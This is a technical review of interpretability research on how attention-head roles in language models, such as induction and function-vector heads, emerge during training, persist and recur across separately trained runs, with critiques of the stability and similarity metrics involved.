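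In ordinary training, induction heads are less stable. Xu compared the set of induction heads when they first formed with the final set in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The Jaccard similarity was only 0.29 to 0.33, but the early checkpoints contained two thirds of the final induction heads. These results can both be true if the early set is larger. For example, if five heads qualify early and three at the end, with two in common, the early set contains two thirds of the final one but the similarity is $2/6 \approx 0.33$.

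Xu then used group ablation to test the heads that had dropped out. Some had become attention sinks, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, and removing them still impaired the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, since finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one step of induction. The attention test counts both groups as lost, so the similarity of about a third makes the working circuit appear to have changed more than it did. Some early induction heads, such as (4,4) in Pythia-1B, kept the role to the end.

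Model size may also matter. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the heads of Pythia-14M differed in induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some heads weakened substantially while others grew stronger, which suggests that heads in the larger model compensate for each other.

### From induction to function vectors

Some heads that stop performing induction take on a different role. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which help a model infer its task from a few examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", such a head contributes a signal that the task is to name the capital.

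To measure this, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:", so that the examples no longer show the task. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average and see whether the right answer becomes more probable:

$$S_{FV}(h) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ h \text{ replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

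If the replacement raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.35, the score for that prompt is 0.25. The actual prompts have ten examples each, and Yin and Steinhardt average the scores over 37 tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads' induction and function-vector scores through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B. In every model, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with the highest function-vector scores had early induction scores about as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. The heads with the highest final induction scores had low function-vector scores throughout training.

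This one-way pattern is partly due to the order in which the roles appear. Induction was in place 15,000 steps before function-vector scores began to rise, so a head had time to be an induction head first. To go the other way, a head would have had to become a function-vector head after step 16,000 and then switch to a role that other heads already filled. The lack of such cases is evidence about the later part of training, but it doesn't show that function-vector heads need an induction stage.

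Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, with training replacing induction once the better mechanism is available. Or the heads may keep doing induction while taking on other roles, which would lower their induction scores by dividing their attention.

Yin and Steinhardt's main argument against a combined role comes from ablation. When they removed function-vector heads but spared the top 2% of induction heads, the models still got much worse at learning tasks from examples. Pure function-vector heads are therefore important, which is surprising if the function-vector mechanism depends on induction. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the idea that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism doesn't explain those. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see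 whether function-vector heads still develop.

The same ablations show that the two roles contribute to different abilities. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. But in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for another measure, how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues used this measure when they linked induction heads to in-context learning.

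Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations on their 3-billion-parameter models and found the same division. They also traced the heads and found that the twelve strongest function-vector heads in the grown model descend from eight heads in the starting model, compared with four for the induction heads. Half of the twelve descend from two heads in layer 3, (3,13) and (3,15), whereas the main induction heads descend from layer 2. The largest groups of induction and function-vector heads therefore have different ancestors. This complicates the developmental account, although the heads in layer 3 could still have gone through an induction stage.

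*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives a reason to treat function vectors as a separate role rather than improved copying. It compares function-vector heads with concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of the exact token. In translation prompts, patching the function-vector heads changed the language of the answer, while patching the concept heads changed its meaning. Removing either group lowered translation accuracy by a similar amount, so ablation alone would not have distinguished the two roles. A head that moves from induction to function vectors probably switches from contributing the content of the answer to contributing the kind of answer required.

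### Which roles stay with one head

The evidence on persistence comes from different tests, so the table compares findings rather than rates of turnover.

| Role | Signs that the same head keeps it | Signs that heads lose or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | In Pythia-160M and 410M, the main final head already had distinctive weights by step 1,000 | In one small model, two such heads began as n-gram heads |
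| Induction | (4,4) in Pythia-1B; most top heads in the grown model descend from two early ones | Early and final sets overlap by about a third; some heads move to function vectors |
| Function-vector | Average scores rise from step 16,000 to the end | Many of the heads performed induction earlier |
| Carrying the subject's number | The leading head stays in 4 of 11 runs | The leading head changes in 7 of 11 runs |
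| Name mover and successor | None for the main heads in Pythia-160M | (4,6) and (5,9) lose their roles |

The n-gram case comes from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). N-gram heads help predict short, common word sequences. Two of them became previous-token heads, and a third became a head for matching brackets. In the same model, head (0,0) was responsible for phrases ending in "ago", such as "years ago", at about step 8,500. By the end of training, head (1,0) had taken over, though it had shown no earlier involvement.

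*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that general roles stay with their heads while narrow ones move. When OLMo-7B answered factual questions, general heads dominated early in training and were fairly stable, while heads tied to particular answers seemed to change roles. The MLPs also appeared more stable than the heads, as the number neurons were in Pythia-1B. Some heads that had become inactive took on specialised functions late in training, so early inactivity doesn't settle a head's final role.

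The general roles in the table also have easier tests, since a head can keep its attention pattern after the model stops depending on it. The score for carrying the subject's number depends on the head's share of a causal effect, so a head can lose its lead just because another one improves. If Yao and colleagues had scored heads only by their attention to the subject, (15,7) might have looked more stable. The ten Pythia-410M seeds would allow a fairer comparison if researchers chose the leading heads for induction and agreement by necessity and sufficiency at the same checkpoints.

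## Comparing the heads of independently trained models

All ten Pythia-410M runs developed heads that carry the subject's number, but that comparison started from a role the researchers already knew how to test. In their ICML paper *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether, for any head in one model, a separately trained copy of the model contains a head with a similar attention pattern.

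They trained 1,210 small models resembling GPT-2, in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of four choices: 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or attention only, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. Each was trained 50 times, on 2 billion tokens of web text from C4. The other two configurations have 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, like GPT-2 small, and one uses Adam and the other AdamW. Each was trained five times, on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, also a collection of web text. Runs of the same configuration differ only in their random seed.

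### From attention patterns to a stability score

Bali and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and calculate a stability score for each of its heads:

1. They give the anchor and a second run the same prompt and compare the head's attention pattern with that of each head in the same layer of the second run. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions throughout and 0 if they never put weight on the same token.
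2. They average each pair's similarity over 100 prompts.
3. They keep the highest average, which identifies the head's best match in the second run.
4. They repeat this for every other run and average the best-match scores.

In symbols, with $A_h(p)$ for the attention pattern of head $h$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ for the number of runs:

$$s_n(h,g) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_g(p)\big) \qquad\quad S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\,\neq\,\text{anchor}}\ \max_{g}\ s_n(h,g)$$

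Here $g$ runs over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. A layer's stability is the average of $S_h$ over its heads.

Attention patterns are convenient for comparing heads across runs because each entry refers to a pair of tokens, and the tokens are the same in every run, whereas heads' output vectors have no shared coordinates. Searching the whole layer avoids pairing heads by index number. Averaging before the search prevents a head from matching different candidates on different prompts.

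### A dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, MLPs and the Adam optimiser, stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the output. Most of the deeper configurations showed a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. These models also had the widest gap between their most and least stable layers, but the 12-layer models were trained on more text from a different source, so depth is not the only difference.

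A head's closest match in another run might be in a neighbouring layer. When Bali and colleagues let heads match candidates in any layer, scores rose only slightly and the dip remained. Most best matches still came from the same layer, though matches from adjacent layers were more common in the middle of the model.

They also tested whether the unstable heads matter. They set each anchor head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to be more negative in later layers, meaning that less stable heads there contributed more to the model's predictions. But Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and with eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant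 at the 5% level. Their suggestion that the most critical heads may be the hardest to replicate therefore has weak support.

### When two heads share one match

Nothing in the procedure stops several anchor heads from choosing the same partner. Suppose that heads A and B in the anchor have these similarities to the two heads of another run:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
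| Head B | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Both heads match X, so the layer's stability is $(0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875$. If each candidate could be matched only once, the best arrangement would pair A with X and B with Y, and the average would be $(0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75$. The score also depends on which run is the anchor. With the second run as the anchor, X matches A at 0.90 and Y matches B at 0.60, so the stability is 0.75 instead of 0.875.

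Best matching is reasonable for testing whether some head in the other run attends in a similar way. If one run has two previous-token heads and another has one, they count as agreeing, which is correct if recurrence means only that a role is present. But best matching is a poor measure of whether two runs divide the work among their heads in the same way, which is closer to what a circuit describes.

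### Short prompts and the first token

Bali and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the 100 prompts, which are 15 to 80 tokens long. In a separate test, they cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens.

Part of the fall follows from the geometry of attention patterns. In "The cat sat down", an ideal previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token both attend to "The" at the first two positions. At "The" no other token is available, and at "cat" the first token is also the previous one. The heads differ only at "sat" and "down", so their cosine similarity is $2/4 = 0.5$ even though their roles are entirely different. On a text of $n$ tokens it is $2/n$, or 0.04 for 50 tokens.

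Attention to the first token causes a larger problem on prompts of any length. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token, and the remaining 10% on tokens that never coincide. For a late token in the text, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that attending to the start of the text roughly turns a head off. In the GPT-2 medium model they examined, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter when it attends to the start marker than it does on average for other tokens. At that ratio, the 10% of attention on other words would contribute about twice as much to the head's output as the 90% on the start marker. The two heads would score 0.99 even though they pass on information about different words.

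Heads with identical attention patterns can still have different roles. For example, a score based only on attention would match the name movers in GPT-2 small with the negative name movers, which have the opposite effect.

### What an untrained model would score

Bali and colleagues don't report a baseline from either untrained models or shuffled prompts. This matters because even untrained heads score above zero. With small random weights, a head spreads its attention fairly evenly, so two such heads have similar attention patterns.

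The published settings allow a rough estimate. In the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.0354. Each component of a query or key adds up 512 inputs, a head has 64 components, and the model divides the attention scores by 8. The scores that enter the softmax then have a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\sqrt{64} \times 512 \times 0.0354^2}{8} \approx 0.64$$

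For two unrelated heads, the expected similarity over a long row of the attention pattern is about $e^{-\sigma^2} \approx 0.66$. Early rows cover few tokens and are more alike, which raises the expected similarity for a 50-token text to close to 0.8. By this estimate, untrained heads would look more stable than the trained heads of layer 5.

Training makes attention patterns sharper, and sharp patterns can differ from one another more than diffuse ones can. The dip could therefore mark the layers whose heads have specialised most. The score of 1.0 in layer 1 could come from eight heads that all do something simple, such as spreading their attention evenly.

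Bali and colleagues also measured how similar each head is to the others in its own layer of the same run, and found that this similarity varies across layers in the same way as stability. Heads within the same early or late layer resemble one another, while heads in the middle layers are the most distinct. When all the candidates are alike, every head will have a good match. A fairer score might subtract the average similarity to all candidates from the similarity to the best one. With invented numbers, an early layer with a best match of 1.00 and an average of 0.98 would score 0.02, while a middle layer with 0.70 and 0.35 would score 0.35, reversing the order of the two layers.

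*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends another baseline, which re-pairs the inputs at random so that one model's response to one text is compared with the other model's response to a different text. Repeating this many times shows how high the similarity score gets by chance. The method then rescales the score so that a value near the top of that range becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. Applied to attention patterns on texts of equal length, this baseline would separate agreement that depends on the content of the text from agreement that doesn't. Previous-token heads would still match after the re-pairing because they attend to the same positions whatever the text says, while heads that attend to names would not.

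*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 open models from 38 families, with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. It measures the total attention each token of a document receives, without matching heads between models. A model's profile agreed with the consensus of the other models at 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. As a control, the paper also compared profiles with the consensus for a different document, and agreement was only 0.02. Very different models therefore distribute attention similarly across a document's tokens, even though their heads have no one-to-one correspondence. Because the totals combine all the heads, they don't show how each model divides that attention into roles.

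### Weight decay

Unlike the Adam runs, the AdamW runs applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Stability was clearly higher with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but improved little in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on a standard test set stayed nearly the same. If the gain in stability reflects shared roles, a routine training setting could make circuits easier to transfer between models with almost no loss in performance.

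Bali and colleagues trained the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models at a learning rate of 0.0001 with both Adam and AdamW, so learning rate does not confound that comparison. For GPT-2 small, they used 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so the improvement with AdamW could come from weight decay, the higher learning rate or both.

They chose AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Their table of 26 correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight are for 2-layer models, where a correlation across layers can only be 1 or −1, and one of those eight is positive. The other 18 are negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96, but only four of them would be significant on their own. The consistent sign still suggests a real tendency.

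That tendency may reflect sharpness more than roles. Larger query weights produce larger attention scores and so sharper patterns, while weight decay tends to flatten them. In the estimate for untrained heads, halving $\sigma$ from 0.64 to 0.32 raises the similarity of two unrelated long rows from 0.66 to 0.90, even though neither head has learned anything. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW keeps the heads' outputs smaller. They did not check whether attention patterns are flatter in the AdamW runs, or whether previous-token and induction heads appear more reliably there. Standard role tests on the published models could settle this.

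### Is the residual stream steadier than the heads?

The residual stream appeared much more stable across runs than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues suggest that the training objective and the shared stream lead different runs toward similar representations, even when their heads attend differently. This would help explain why separate runs produce similar predictions.

The two results come from different measures, however. The residual-stream result uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar each pair of prompts is within a given layer of each model, then compares those similarities between the two models. CKA does not require matching parts of one model to parts of the other, and it does not change if all of one model's vectors are rotated together. The head score requires matching each head with one in the other model and comparing the two entry by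 entry. A CKA of 0.9 therefore cannot be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7.

CKA can also be high by accident. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) showed that the usual version rises with the ratio of features to samples, even for random data. For unrelated random vectors, the simplest form of CKA comes to about

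$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

where $d$ is the number of independent features and $n$ the number of samples. With 512 features and 100 prompts, that is 0.84. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a corrected estimator largely removes the spurious similarity, but Bali and colleagues mention no such correction.

The 0.84 figure is only a guide, because they used a different form of CKA and real activations have far fewer independent directions of variation than features. With 20 independent directions, the same formula gives 0.17. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the baseline grows with a layer's effective dimension, so it may also differ between layers. Without a baseline for each layer, we can't tell how much of the gap between heads and residual stream is real. It would be fairer to calculate corrected CKA for the outputs of whole attention layers as well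 as for the stream.

### The same role in a different place

A head can have a low stability score even when the other run contains a head with the same role, because the score depends on the prompts and some roles produce a recognisable pattern only on suitable text. An induction head, for example, shows its pattern only when a sequence repeats. On a varied 40-token prompt without repetition, two induction heads may attend to different tokens and look unrelated. Bali and colleagues never label the heads by role, so their results don't show whether the familiar types are among the stable heads or the unstable ones.

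Studies that look for heads with a specific role find more agreement between runs, though not on where those heads are. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to the word before it. The study followed nine runs of Pythia-14M through all 154 checkpoints. In every run, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

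Rivière and Trott take this split as a sign that one ability may rest on different mechanisms, but location alone can't establish that, and they ablated heads only in the main runs. The heads also may not be specific to ambiguous words. The disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun in the main test sentences, and the heads in the 14M model were sensitive to its position. They may largely be previous-token heads. Trott found that the layers of previous-token heads varied in a similar way in runs of the same size.

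*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a preprint, makes a stronger case for different mechanisms. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model has to repeat a secret code word mentioned earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task. To find the heads involved, Xu looked for those whose output varied in many independent directions from one text to another. In the run with seed 42, these were four heads in layer 0, the first layer, while in the other five runs they were in layers 5 to 7.

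Ablation confirmed the difference for seed 42. At step 4,000, removing its four layer-0 heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. Removing the heads at the positions of the late heads Xu had identified in seed 271 did not lower its accuracy either. In seed 271, removing those late heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the layer-0 heads with the same numbers as seed 42's four lowered it about as much, to 25%.

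Xu concludes that both runs use these four layer-0 heads and that seed 271 also uses the late ones. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because head numbers don't correspond across seeds and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four heads from layer 0 would damage seed 271. Xu's control for that run removed random heads only from layers 6 and 7, so it can't rule this out.

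Even so, the two runs appear to differ in more than where their heads are located. Layer-0 heads read only the tokens and their positions, so seed 42 can find the code word without help from earlier heads. Seed 271 also depends on heads in later layers, which can use the output of earlier ones. Xu measured attention patterns only in seed 42, where the heads attend back to the code word, so it is unclear whether the late heads in seed 271 do the same job in a different way. Xu also links the late heads to better performance on harder texts, with longer gaps and distracting words, where seed 271 reached 66% and seed 42 reached 33%. However, seed 42 had scored 94% on those texts at step 800 and 22% at step 4,000, so which seed does better depends on the checkpoint.

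### Recurring roles in different numbers of heads

Models can also share a role but differ in how many heads perform it. Xu removed induction heads from larger models, starting with the most selective, until the models could no longer continue repeated sequences. Removing two heads eliminated nearly all of this ability in OLMo-1B, and removing four did so in OLMoE-1B-7B. In Pythia-1B, six heads accounted for 99% of the effect, and removing eleven eliminated the ability. Best matching would work badly in such cases, because the many weaker heads of one model have no close counterpart in a model that relies on two sharp ones.

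The way the roles combine also appears to recur across models. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads lowered induction accuracy from 4.05% to zero in Pythia-1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo-1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected if induction heads rely on previous-token heads in all three. Accuracy starts low because the texts are random tokens. The controls are less convincing for OLMoE, where removing random heads lowered accuracy to 1.30%. Xu lists the same control figures for the experiment that removed three or four induction heads, so the controls may not match the larger sets of previous-token heads in size.

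### Do all models have the same share of specialised heads?

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of a model's heads have identifiable specialised roles, whatever the model's size. A constant share would suggest that training produces a predictable mix of roles, but the figure depends heavily on how Xu counted specialised heads.

Xu ranked the heads by how varied their output was during training and kept the top 30 in models with 144 heads, or the top 80 in a model with 384. Xu then tested each of these heads for six roles: induction, and attention to the previous token, an earlier duplicate, the first token, the current token, or tokens a few places back. Xu assigned each head the role with the highest selectivity, provided that role's target received at least 30 times the attention other positions received. In a text of 256 tokens, a head can meet this threshold with only about a tenth of its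 attention.

| Model | All heads | Heads tested | Heads given a role | Share of all heads | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 30 | 28 | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 16.9% | 20.8% |

Xu tested only about 21% of the heads in each model, so the share that passed could not be higher than that. Most of the selected heads did pass, so the result was a little below 21%. Xu also notes that at least 70% of the heads in Pythia-410M pass the first-token test at the same threshold, so testing all the heads would have put that model's share at 70% or more.

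Xu supports this with a second count, which includes every head whose induction score is higher than 99% of scores for randomly chosen target positions. They make up 18.1% of heads in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M, but 25.8% in Pythia-1B, 4.7% in OLMo-1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar size.

The mix of roles varied even where the share did not. Of the 28 heads in the GPT-2-style model, 14 mainly attend to the current token and none mainly attend to the first token. In Pythia-410M, 20 of the 65 heads attend to the first token. The table includes only one run of each model, so it can't show how much the share or the mix would change with another seed.

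In the same preprint, each of the three models has one head that attends almost exclusively to the previous token. These heads are (6,9), (3,2) and (5,2), with selectivities between about 24,000 and 82,000. These numbers exaggerate how exceptional the heads are. On a text of 256 tokens, raising a head's attention to the previous token from 90% to 99% increases its selectivity about elevenfold, because the attention left for all other tokens falls from 10% to 1%.

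### Matched heads, neurons and outputs

If two heads in different runs did the same thing, we might expect to be able to merge the models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) tried this with MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different seeds. Unlike GPT-2, BERT fills in missing words and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The method matches heads by how strongly their outputs correlate, reorders one model's heads to match the other's, and averages the two sets of weights. The strongest correlations were scattered across head numbers, as expected if the numbers are arbitrary.

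Matching the heads helped only a little. The merged model's loss was 3.71 higher than that of the originals, compared with 3.97 higher when the method ignored the boundaries between heads. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.25. Merging is a far stricter test than checking whether a role recurs, because the weights of the matched heads, and of the MLPs merged along with them, must be close enough for averaging to work.

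Earlier work on single MLP neurons found much less correspondence than the head scores suggest. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model. They called a neuron universal if the difference, its excess correlation, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8, with a baseline of 0.2, has an excess correlation of 0.6 and counts as universal.

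In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons counted as universal. That is about 1.3%, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons have a clear function, such as responding to a single word, a topic, or the previous token. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training in five models and found that more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss.

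The 1% to 5% figure for neurons is the share that pass a threshold after a baseline is subtracted, while the head stability of 0.7 or more is an average similarity with nothing subtracted. The contrast between them therefore does not mean that heads are far more universal than neurons. Applying Gurnee and colleagues' approach to heads would mean counting the heads that match a counterpart in the other run better than they match a random mixture of that run's heads.

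Researchers can also compare runs by their predictions alone. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, compares variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ in initial weights, data order or data subset. The variants' next-token probabilities differ but become more similar over training. The abstract reports nothing about heads, although its title mentions mechanisms. Seeds 42 and 271 of Xu's model suggest that models can make similar predictions with different circuits. Both learned to retrieve the code word, but only one depends on heads in the last layers.

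## Why a role recurs while the head that performs it varies

Separately trained models develop the same simple roles at similar points in training, but in different heads, and they sometimes solve the same task with different circuits. Researchers can study the causes in small models by changing the data, or holding part of a network fixed, and training again. There is good causal evidence on why the induction role appears and weaker evidence on which head gets it. Explanations of why the role later moves to another head are mostly conjecture.

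### Three parts that are useful only together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a task that requires induction. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. For "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

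To explain the abrupt change, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which fixes part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training while the rest learns as usual. They identified three parts:

- A head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches the current token against those copies.
- The induction head copies the label it has found to the output.

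With the first part clamped, the loss still dropped suddenly, but this took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. With the first two clamped, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The plateau therefore comes from learning several parts that depend on one another, and no single part has to appear suddenly.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the output is a product of three quantities. In its simplest form, each quantity is a single number, the target is 1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

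$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

and changes $b$ and $c$ in the same way. While $b$ and $c$ are small, improving $a$ barely helps, so $a$ hardly grows. If all three start at 0.1, the product needs about 8 units of time to reach 10% of the target and only 2 more to reach 90%. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, $a$ reaches 90% in 2.2 units without a plateau. Starting all three at 0.05 adds 10 units to the wait but leaves the final rise just as fast.

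The three parts also respond to different features of the data. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, the model learned matching more slowly, but not copying. Using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

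### Which part comes first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the order of learning mathematically for a similar task and an even simpler two-layer model with one head per layer. They showed that if all weights start at zero, training can change the model in only 19 independent ways, however large it is. Three of these, corresponding to copying, matching and attending to the previous token, make up the induction head. A model restricted to these three changes learned almost exactly as the full model did.

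In the three-parameter model, copying always comes first. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so it outputs an average of the context. That average includes the right label, so copying it lowers the loss a little. Matching comes next, because even an untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of the item before it. Precise attention to the previous token comes last, once the other two parts can use it. With $N$ pairs in the context, copying takes time proportional to $N$ to learn, and the complete circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

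This order probably does not apply to language models. In Pythia, strong previous-token attention appears at the start of the window in which induction heads form. Attending to the preceding token is useful in itself for predicting ordinary text, whereas in the toy task it helps only as part of the induction circuit. A language model may therefore already have a working previous-token head when induction begins to develop, as if the first part of the circuit had been clamped.

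### When induction is the only solution

How reliably the circuit forms depends on whether the task has an easier solution. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task to rule out such shortcuts. The context is a series of random vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output the vector that follows this earlier one. There are no fixed pairs to memorise, and nothing marks the matching vector except its correlation with the last one.

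Gonon and colleagues trained transformers with between 2 and 32 layers and varied the context length and the training settings. Models failed to learn the task under some settings, but every model that succeeded had a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. The scores for both heads rose as the loss dropped. The mechanism could also be reused on different data. After training on random vectors, a model with its attention layers frozen could learn to label handwritten characters by adjusting only its input and output layers.

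Recurrent networks and other models without attention did much worse on the same task, even with 30 times as many training steps. The tendency of training to produce this pair of heads therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

The circuit is less reliable when the task allows a shortcut. If the matching items come from a small fixed set, a model can memorise the set and use induction only for those items. If the matching vector has a different average from the others, the model can find it without comparing it with anything.

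Gonon and colleagues also studied why the induction head concentrates its attention so strongly on one token. They fixed a perfect previous-token head and analysed only the matching step. They proved that, under several technical conditions, training that drives the loss to zero also pushes the weights toward the widest possible margin between the right match and the distractors. This explains part of the process in a very small model, but the sudden drop in the loss of deeper transformers remains unexplained.

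### Removing the repetition from text

If the data and training objective produce a role, changing the data should weaken or remove it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested this on web text in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, such as "Mary Smith" occurring twice. They kept the batch size (passages per training step) and context length the same. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, whose scores rose more steeply. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

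They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is how often a token that was followed by B earlier in the text occurs again. Reliability is how often B follows again when it does. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and trained 60 models with different combinations of the two. They fitted a boundary between the models that developed induction heads and those that did not:

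$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be at least about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. With the two values reversed, the share is still 9%, but they don't form. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the earlier continuation would usually be wrong, so it would do little to reduce the training loss.

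In fully synthetic data where each token was drawn independently of the one before it, even very frequent and reliable repetition produced no heads that passed the attention test for induction. Other measures did show some induction-like behaviour in these models. Near the boundary, at a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data, like language, had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, and the tokens also fell into categories.

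These experiments are the most direct evidence for convergent functional pressure, because they change the proposed cause and the role disappears. They cover only one role. The models also trained on just a billion tokens, so some without induction heads might have developed them with more training. A comparable test for S-inhibition would vary how often ruling out a repeated name helps predict the training text.

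### What sets the date

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$, measured in tokens per passage. They found that the number of training steps before induction scores begin to rise is about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference. The table shows what the formula gives for three settings.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
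|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 820 million |

For Pythia, the predicted date is slightly earlier than the observed one, which lies between steps 512 and 1,000. This is expected, because the formula predicts when the rise starts, and a head passes a threshold later. The table also shows that with much smaller batches, the same role should begin to emerge after less than a tenth as many tokens, so the figure of about 2 billion tokens does not apply to language models in general. The Pythia and PolyPythias runs all use the same batch size and context length, which is probably a large part of why they agree so closely.

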